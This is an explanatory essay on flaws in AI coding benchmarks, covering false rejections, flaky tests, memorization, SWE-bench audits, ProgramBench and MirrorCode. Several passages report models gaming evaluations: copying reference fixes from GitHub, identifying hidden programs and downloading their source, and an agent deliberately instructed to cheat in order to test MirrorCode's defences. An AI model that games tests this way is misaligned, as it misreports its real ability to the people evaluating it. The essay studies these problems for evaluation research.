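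Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are *blockers*, which a solution must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

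Ordinary tests check behaviour. Another check runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't be testing the fix. Further checks limit which files the model may change and by how much, and a language model reviews the code's style. Each task's author looks for false passes by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

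One task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical to a correct program's, so no test of the output could detect the mistake. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. This was a blocker, and the solution failed.

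A maintainer could reasonably object to that, but a zero for it means something different from a zero for a program that doesn't work. Blockers also depend on individual judgment, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable.

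Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough model would fix both. The reference solutions needed similar care, and in 80% of the tasks they differ from the change the project originally accepted. The reviews often found subtle edge cases in the original code.

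| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 was less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and is more than 21 points behind on the new one. The two versions differ in both tasks and criteria, so the scores don't show how much of the change comes from the extra blockers.

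## Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also fail a program that meets every requirement of the task. Such a *false rejection* loses the program one test under partial credit but the whole task under all-or-nothing grading. Benchmark designers can easily miss the fault because they usually check tests by running the reference solution, which passes because the tests were written around it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects that its researchers found in the grading of their own tasks, including 24 that caused correct work to be rejected and two that caused wrong work to be accepted.

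### What one bad test costs

Suppose that one test in a thousand is invalid, meaning that correct programs fail it, and that invalid tests occur independently. The chance that a task with n tests contains at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. A perfect model, whose programs always do what the task text asks, would get these scores:

| Tests per task | Tasks with an invalid test | Strict score | Average pass fraction |
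|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 52 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 770 | 53.7% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

At the ProgramBench median of 770 tests per task, about 54% of tasks are impossible to pass. Each invalid test lowers a task's partial credit by only 1/770, so the average pass fraction hardly changes.

Invalid tests probably come in groups too, since one unstated function name can break a whole file of tests. If the 770 tests form 40 equal clusters, and each cluster is valid or invalid as a whole, then at the same 0.1% rate only 3.9% of tasks contain an invalid test. The average pass fraction is still 99.9%.

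Partial credit gives less protection on SWE-bench, where the median task has only one fail-to-pass test. If that test wrongly rejects a correct patch, the patch gets no credit for the fix under either partial-credit or all-or-nothing grading.

False rejections mostly hurt strong models, whereas false passes mostly help weak ones. Let a again be the share of programs that are correct and m the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and let r be the share of correct programs that they reject. Then

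$$\text{strict score}=a(1-r)+(1-a)\,m$$

The company Datacurve estimated how often the tests misjudge patches in SWE-Bench Pro and in its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, and a language model judged whether each patch worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in its own benchmark doing better, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

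With the SWE-Bench Pro error rates, a model that is right 10% of the time would score about 15%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 69%. The errors would shrink an 80-point difference to 54 points.

### Details that the task never states

The unstated detail in pylint-4551 was a function's name, but it can also be a particular value or message that the test requires. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task to fix a Django date field that crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the bug report doesn't mention. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

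*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) gives an example from astropy, an astronomy library. A user wanted an error message that names the missing columns in a table. The test accepts only the developers' wording, so an equally clear message worded differently fails.

### sympy-18199: one issue in the text, three in the tests

OpenAI calls tests like these *narrow*, because they enforce one way of writing the solution. It calls tests *wide* if they check features that the task text doesn't mention. Its example is the tests for sympy-18199, a SWE-bench Verified task from the mathematics library SymPy.

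The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that x<sup>n</sup> and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In issue #18212, a user reported that it misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Both 289 (17 × 17) and 0<sup>5</sup> leave no remainder when divided by 17, so the function should have returned 0 as a root.

To fix the function for a prime p such as 17, it is enough to check whether p divides a and, if so, return 0. A power of x is divisible by 17 only if x is, so 0 is then the only root from 0 to 16.

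The developers did much more than that. Their change resolved issues #17373, #17377 and #18212 and extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). Composite moduli need extra work. For example, the square of x leaves remainder 1 on division by 15 when x is 1, 4, 11 or 14, and one way to find these four roots is to solve the problem for 3 and for 5 and then combine the answers.

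The SWE-bench task text copies only issue #18212, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Wang and colleagues checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand and found 12 in which the developers' change resolved several issues but the task text described only one.

### Task text that points the wrong way

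The task description in sympy-18199 is accurate but incomplete. In other tasks, the description contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows them fails.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from vuls, a security scanner. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. In the hidden test, the scanner can't read the name of one application, which is in a folder called `Sample.app`. Two agents followed the instructions and reported the folder's name, `Sample.app`. The test expects `Sample`, because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step the instructions left out.

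### Tests that depend on chance or on the machine

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuing work on one project, lists common causes such as outside services, random data, checks that depend on the time, and parts of a program that run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers ran each suite three times and removed every test whose result varied.

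Running each test three times on a correct program catches only the flakiest tests. A test that fails a correct program once in 100 runs will pass three times in a row 97% of the time, yet a suite with ten such tests would fail a correct program almost one time in ten. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code often lacks the information needed to recognise flakiness, so reading the tests is no substitute for running them.

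Other tests give the same result every time on one machine but a different result on another. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) reports 28 tests that failed after a change of operating system, browser or version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

Random failures seem to be rare on SWE-bench Verified. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. They ran the grading six times for each patch, including three times with very little processing power. Only two patches, both for the same task, gave mixed results.

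Another 23 patches (1.2%) gave the same result in all six runs, but that result differed from the archived one. Nine were for two tasks whose tests fetch a web page, and the rerun had no network connection. For another seven, the list of required tests had changed. The last seven were for one Django task, and their results matched the archive on a second machine for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

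Some grading environments also favour the reference solution. To stop agents from downloading answers, a grader may block the internet and supply only the library versions that the reference solution uses. Ding, Tong and colleagues rebuilt such a grader for 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks chosen as likely to have this problem. The reference solution passed on all 11, but the grader rejected six of 15 other patches that had passed the official tests. All six passed once the researchers added the library versions those patches needed.

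SWE-Bench Pro's own grader had simpler faults. It sometimes started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, crashed, and reported that no tests had run. In one task, it skipped a test because some software was missing, then counted the test as failed. In another, every correct patch had to update an example settings file that the hidden tests also changed. The two edits conflicted, so the grader couldn't install the tests, and 44 runs by two models failed.

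Time and memory limits can also decide a result. To set new limits for version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified largely to remove unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as more reliable than the original benchmark.

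On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks. It had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 tasks (35.5%) and too wide in 26 (18.8%), and 7 tasks (5.1%) had other problems.

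The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble with them, and an unfair test is one cause of such trouble. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. The other 362 tasks may contain unfair tests too, since o3 could pass a narrow test every time if it happened to make the same choice as the developers.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text and tests of all 500 tasks and had each model assess whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved.

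The audit also affects METR's study of what maintainers would accept, which assumed in its main analysis that they would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR made this assumption partly because people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. If maintainers would have accepted some of those patches, the reported gap of 24.2 percentage points between test scores and maintainer review is too large.

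### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro and Scale AI's revision

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew that advice less than five months later in a post titled *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8, 2026.

This audit started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways. In the first review, AI agents repeatedly explored each project and ran its tests before a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of 731), and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

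Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak, rather than tests that reject correct programs. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two reviews have similar totals, 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

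Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, released a repaired version on September 22, 2026. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, cite OpenAI's estimate and report more defects than OpenAI did. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded another 89, or 66% in total.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement missing from the task text | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct programs |
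| Task text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct programs |
| Fault in the grading setup | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct programs |
| Task text gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Accepts wrong programs |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The first two rows contain 156 tasks, or 21%, which is close to OpenAI's figures without the weak tests. Faults in the grading setup account for most of the difference between 66% and 30%. Many of the repairs only reduced the number of tests that the grader ran, so the old setup didn't necessarily reject a correct program in every one of the 228 tasks.

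On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of 11 systems scores 87.2%. No agent solved the vuls task in the researchers' earlier runs, but all five systems they tried solved it once the instructions mentioned removing the `.app` ending. Models may also reproduce some solutions from their training data, because the developers' fixes were public before the models were trained.

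### How many tasks, and how much it changes scores

Estimates vary with the benchmark and what the reviewers counted. The last row comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share | What the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 hard ones | 59.4% | Material flaws in the tests or text (OpenAI) |
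| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 23% | Some reasonable fix would fail (Aggarwal and Hu) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 13.6% | The developers' change doesn't match the issue (Wang and colleagues) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% | Broken for any reason (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 35% | Some reasonable fix would fail (Aggarwal and Hu) |
| SWE-Gym | 2,265 | 48% | The tests reject a valid alternative fix |

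The 13.6% figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues weren't looking for narrow tests in general. Only the astropy task met their definition of a test that requires unstated wording. But some of the mismatches they found, such as a change that only completes an earlier one, don't make a task unfair.

A language model's flags can be wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu checked theirs by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests of flagged tasks to remove the unstated requirements. The unfixed code still had to fail the new tests, and patches that had passed the old tests still had to pass. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed.

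Loosening any test will let more patches through, even if the test was fair. The researchers therefore made the same model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected some of them, and in four of the five tasks the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

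If all the newly passing patches were correct, which is the upper limit, each of the 30 leading agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. The stronger SWE-ABS tests lowered the average score of 30 leading agents by 14.56 points, so the errors from rejecting correct patches and from accepting wrong ones may be of similar size. They don't fully cancel out, because they occur on different tasks and affect agents differently. With the looser tests, 28 of the 30 agents would change rank.

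Fixing a benchmark's defects doesn't always change its rankings much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958.

### Passing an unfair test from memory

A model can pass a test that depends on an unstated detail by guessing the detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or reproducing it from its training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and many companies train their models on public code.

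In OpenAI's example, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information evidently came from the model's training, since the parameter didn't yet exist in the code it was working on.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that benchmark had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore affect scores as much as half a year of progress. This doesn't prove that memory produced the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the details.

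OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns each about every task. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it didn't reveal too much. Each of the three models reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

Exposure can look like progress. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have tests that require an unstated detail, and a model writes correct code for 80% of each kind of task. If it never supplies the unstated details, it solves 64 of the other 80 tasks and none of the 20, so it scores 64%. A new version that programs no better but has memorized half of the details solves eight more tasks and scores 72%.

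Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-Bench Pro. By July the best model had scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers had found about 180 tasks with faults other than weak tests. Even if all the model's failures were on these tasks, it must have passed at least 36 of them.

Some models looked up the answer instead of remembering it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the network prevents copying, but a model can still use what it learned in training.

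### Remedies and what they cost

Human review is slow and misses things. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench took about 5,100 reviews and left at least 82 tasks that later reviewers considered flawed. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the reference solution wrote a program from the new text. The repair counted only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rerunning the reference solution, though it covers only one alternative program per task.

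Review by language models is far cheaper. Aggarwal and Hu needed only one call to each of two models per task. On 206 tasks with known answers, the models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Those were clear cases, so accuracy is probably lower on borderline tasks. The SWE-Gym audit required stronger evidence. It counted a task as unfair only if an agent produced a valid alternative fix and the tests rejected it when the agent ran them.

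When reviewers find an unfair test, they can add the missing requirement to the task text. This keeps the tests as strict as before but can reveal the solution. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs both avoided giving the answer away and passed a second audit. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked how the reference solution was written, because stating that requirement would have described the solution.

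The alternative is to test behaviour that a user can observe. For pylint-4551, a test could run pyreverse on the user's example and check that the diagram shows the type, whatever the new function is called. Somebody has to write such tests, and they can easily be too loose. One test that Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote for Aggarwal and Hu accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

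A grader can also accept several solutions without running tests. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore each project and write a weighted checklist that any correct patch should satisfy. A language model then marked each patch against the checklist. The checklist cost $0.25 for a typical task, and marking a patch cost half a cent.

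The researchers compared these marks with the test results for 7,291 patches on SWE-bench Verified. When one patch for a task had passed the tests and another had failed, the passing patch got the higher mark about 83% of the time. Some disagreements came from unfair tests, but others arose because the language model missed faults that would have stopped the program from running. The checklists also favored passing patches that resembled the reference solution.

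## ProgramBench and MirrorCode: similar tasks, different tests

Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench. On MirrorCode, its solve rate was 56.0%, the highest of the three models listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) when that benchmark came out in June. The tasks are nearly the same in both benchmarks: a model gets a command-line program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. Without internet access, it must write a new program that behaves identically, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. But the tests are very different, and so are the programs chosen and the time and money a model can spend.

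### How an agent wrote the ProgramBench tests

Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench from 200 open-source projects, most written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The smallest has 212 lines of code and the median has 8,635, while FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter each have well over a million. The researchers compiled each project, removed the source code, and set the file permissions so a model can run the program but can't open the file. The model can write its own version in any language.

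The researchers blocked internet access because models in early trials looked up the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, worked out which project a program came from and copied the source code from GitHub. They also tried allowing internet access and using nine language-model judges to detect cheating afterwards. A majority of the judges flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but the judges often disagreed. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had read the source code of third-party libraries that were on the machine, and the judges split five to four on whether this was cheating.

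The projects' own tests were of little use for grading. Fifty-nine of the 200 projects had none, and most of the others had unit tests, which call functions inside the code by name. A rewrite with its own structure would fail such tests for the same reason that valid fixes fail in pylint-4551. Yang and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, write tests that only run the program and check what it does. Unlike the models that later attempt the tasks, this agent could read the original source code. It worked in a loop:

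1. The agent explores the program, its code and its documentation. It keeps any existing tests that check the program's behaviour from the outside.
2. It writes new tests and measures which lines of the original program they run.
3. It writes more tests for the lines that haven't run.
4. A linter, which is a script that searches code for suspicious patterns, flags tests with weak checks, and the agent revises them.
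5. At the end, the researchers run every test several times on the original program and delete any test that doesn't pass each time. They also delete every test that a dummy program passes.

The loop produced far more tests than simpler methods. A single prompt asking for a whole suite gave an average of 27.8 tests per task, and six specialised prompts gave 51.7. With the loop, most tasks had between 200 and 2,000. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, about a fifth of which come from the projects' existing suites. The smallest suite has 224 tests and the largest has 14,645.

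Without the linter, many of these tests would have checked very little. Here is one of the weak tests that Yang and colleagues print:

```python
def test_help_flag(run_binary):
    result = run_binary(["--help"])
    assert result.returncode == 0
```

A return code of 0 means the program finished without reporting an error. Any program that ignores its input and stops normally would pass this test, whether or not it prints help text. The linter checks for 21 patterns like this one. It also flags tests that accept either of two answers or that search the output for text shorter than 15 characters.

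When the agent had the linter and trial runs, a dummy program passed 3.7% of a task's tests on average, compared with 18.5% without them. Both figures are from before the final deletion, which removed the tests a dummy still passed, in 24 tasks. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, and their ranking stayed the same. Tests that were just harder could produce the same ranking, so it doesn't confirm that the checks are better, although Yang and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

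The linter flags tests for revision but doesn't delete them, so some of the patterns it flags survive. The DuckDB test described earlier, one of the paper's sample tests, looks for the letters "Bob" in the output, so a program that ignored the query's condition and always printed the name in the last row would pass. Another sample test, for the compression tool zstd, damages one byte of a compressed file and checks only the return codes before and after. This also matches one of the linter's patterns, but it is a good test because a program has to detect the damage to pass.

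Across 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The results were more mixed, though, for 12 projects that maintain a dedicated suite of tests for the whole program. The generated tests covered more lines than the developers' suite in six of them, but fell more than 11 percentage points short in four, including FFmpeg and the documentation generator Doxygen. They ran only 13% of Doxygen's code.

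### ProgramBench scores since May

When ProgramBench launched in May 2026, none of the nine models solved a task, and only Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost resolved any. Opus 4.7 had the highest share of almost resolved tasks, 3.0%. Sonnet 4.6's share is 1.6% in the paper but 1.0% in *ProgramBench original results* (2026), a copy of the website's leaderboard from May 10. A share of 1.6% is impossible with 200 tasks, because each task counts for half a percentage point. The paper's plots cover only 1,788 of the 1,800 runs, so the researchers may have left failed runs out of the total. If all 12 missing runs were Sonnet 4.6's, three almost resolved tasks out of 188 would give 1.6%.

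In an independent attempt soon afterwards, described in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, nickcheng0921 (2026) chose three C programs on which most models had done well and ran a DeepSeek model on them. Its instructions were to write tests for the original program first, then write the new program and run the tests on it. Again, no task was solved, because none of the runs passed every hidden test.

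One of those three programs was cmatrix, a screensaver that fills a terminal with falling text like that in the film *The Matrix*. It was the first ProgramBench task that a model solved. On May 12, six days after the date on the paper, one of the benchmark's creators announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) that GPT-5.5 had solved it at both its high and extra-high reasoning settings. The model chose C at one setting and Python at the other.

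GPT-5.5 had scored zero on the task at its default setting. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, that attempt cost $1.04, and the program mishandled some colour options and some ways of reading input. At the high setting, the model solved the task for $3.17. It ran the original program with more than 40 combinations of options before writing its own version, then made five small corrections.

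Strict scores rose slowly over the summer and faster in the autumn. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs ProgramBench itself:

| Model | Strict score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 4 of 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7% | 14 of 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 19% | 38 of 200 |

The first two scores are on Vals AI's own pages, *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The third, from November, comes from a copy of the leaderboard whose entries for the two older models match those pages.

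Claude Fable 5 may be better at these tasks than its 2% score suggests. Its safeguards refused some requests or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. The 2% may therefore be Opus 4.8's score. If later versions fell back less often, some of the rise to 19% reflects changes in the safeguards. Effort settings may also have contributed, since Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, while Yang and colleagues used each company's default settings.

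For two recent models, the copied leaderboards also show how many tasks the model almost resolved:

| Model | Strict score | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 0.5% | 60% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 tasks and Muse Wonder Full solved one, although the two models are about ten points apart in the second column. On the strict scores alone, Muse Wonder Full might seem to have barely improved on the models from May, the best of which "almost resolved" 3.0% of tasks.

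However, the two columns come from different runs, so they don't describe the same programs. Readers can't conclude from the table, for instance, that Muse Wonder Full wrote 120 programs that passed at least 95% of their tests and that only one of these passed them all. Differences in effort or agent software between the runs could also explain part of the gap.

### Is ProgramBench impossible?

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hidden tests can require behaviour that a model has no sensible way to discover. An extreme example would be a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone types a secret phrase. A model that can only run the program would have no reason to try the phrase, but an agent that can read the source code could write a test for it.

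The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. The tests use two of its subcommands, `kfreq`, which counts short patterns, and another that finds runs of a repeated letter. Neither appears in the documentation the model gets. According to the post, the agent that wrote the tests knew this.

Yang and colleagues report the opposite. They audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that use an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. In the appendix, they report that they also reviewed all 200 projects and found no supported behaviour entirely absent from what the model starts with.

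The two accounts of seqtk can't both be right, unless the two commands do appear somewhere in the model's files and were overlooked in the post. The post has the stronger evidence for this one task because it names the task and describes the commands, so readers can check the tests for them. The paper gives only totals and few details of how the audit worked. Yang and colleagues also concede that an agent with the source code may write tests for behaviour that is hard to find. But the post gives only one example and doesn't estimate how many tasks have the same problem. If seqtk were the only one, the highest possible strict score would be 99.5%.

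The researchers have a second defence that doesn't depend on the audit. The model can run the original program any number of times, so it can discover any behaviour a test checks by running the same command. This is true even of `kfreq`. There are about 12 million possible five-letter names, and a script that tried a thousand per second would get through them in about three and a half hours, within the six-hour limit. But that would be poor engineering, and Yang and colleagues themselves say that tests of unobservable behaviour would encourage this sort of blind search.

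The appendix also notes that a program in one language can always be rewritten in another, because all general-purpose languages can compute the same things. But this shows only that a correct program exists, and the critics doubt that a model can work out what the program should do.

One reader replied to the post with a different complaint, that the task files list many tests to ignore. The reason given is "gold_fail", meaning that the original program fails them. One suite had 79, about 10% of the total. This fits the last step of the test-writing loop, in which the researchers discard every test that the original program doesn't pass reliably. If the grader ignores these tests, they can't lower anyone's score. But they show that the agent often wrote tests with wrong expectations or unstable results, and a few unstable ones may have passed every trial run and stayed in the suite.

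The same reader noticed a task on which Opus 4.7 passed 2.9% of the tests and Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5%, and concluded that something must be broken. The reader was probably right, but the fault could have been in Opus 4.7's program.

Another objection is that nobody knows how well people would do. If skilled programmers also scored zero, a model's zero would mean much less. Yang and colleagues ran no human study. They guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. A direct comparison would be expensive, but it wouldn't need all 200 tasks. A few programmers working on the smallest programs could at least show whether a careful person can pass every test.

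The last objection in the discussion is that the threshold is too sharp. Combining many tests into one pass-or-fail result makes scores rise later and more steeply but doesn't make a benchmark more informative. The commenter would prefer to see the full distribution of test results.

Yang and colleagues defend the strict score by arguing that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. They also warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of features that work. The first point is only sometimes true. GPT-5.5's first cmatrix program failed on details of option handling, which few people would call fundamental in a screensaver. The second point is sound, but it supports grouping tests by feature. The paper includes the distribution the commenter asked for, although the website's main table shows each model's results at only two thresholds.

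Much of this disagreement comes from two different ideas of what a correct program is. Yang and colleagues treat the original program as the complete specification, so a rewrite without `kfreq` is wrong whether or not the command is documented. A critic who thinks a program should do what its documentation describes would call the same rewrite correct.

The researchers made this choice because they found that people couldn't agree on which behaviours were meaningful and which were accidents of the original code. For instance, whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on whether the program is plotting a satellite's path. They identified five tasks in which such accidents might affect the output, including GROMACS, which simulates molecules, and PROJ, which converts map coordinates. They inspected the tests for those five and found none that depended on an accidental detail.

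Five seems low. For example, the list leaves out the Lua interpreter, even though the Lua language doesn't specify the order in which a loop visits a table's entries. The tests may not depend on that order, but the omission suggests that the search wasn't exhaustive.

Claude Fable 5.2 later solved 38 tasks, which settles the question in the post's title for those tasks. They were possible even in May, when all nine models failed them. The critique may still hold for some of the remaining 162.

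### MirrorCode shows the model most of its tests

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, which also supported the work with a grant. The benchmark has 25 target programs from areas such as bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression. Epoch AI keeps three private and has published the rest.

Each MirrorCode program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Some come from the program's original suite, others use real-world data, and language models helped write the rest. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original, including its error messages. This is stricter than many ProgramBench tests, which may check for just one word in the output.

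On average, the model can see 66% of the tests, and the other 34% are hidden. A built-in tool lets the model run its program on the visible tests at any time and then keep working. The hidden tests are meant to catch programs that just look up the expected output for each visible test. The grader also runs the model's program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a program that calls the original will fail.

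To check these defences, Epoch AI explicitly told an agent to get a high score by cheating. No agent succeeded with the current setup.

To solve a task, a program has to pass both the visible and the hidden tests. The model is told which language to use, whereas in ProgramBench it chooses. For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI leaves out the ten small programs and has each model rebuild the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. That makes 30 tasks, and the model attempts each one three times. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days.

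The leaderboard's scores aren't directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper. The paper covers all 25 programs and up to six languages, with a budget of 1 billion tokens for most attempts and no time limit.

Epoch AI published its first results in April, before the full benchmark was ready. According to the announcement, quoted in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. On harder programs, the models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 could plausibly have rebuilt the programming language Pkl, the hardest task in the announcement, with a larger token budget.

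For the full release, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The range is wide because Epoch AI did not time people doing the task.

Neither model strictly solved gotree, because even the best programs failed one of 2,001 tests, an edge case of a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI fairly describes the result as near-perfect in a footnote, but its main text says that Opus 4.7 "solved" the task, which doesn't match the benchmark's own rule.

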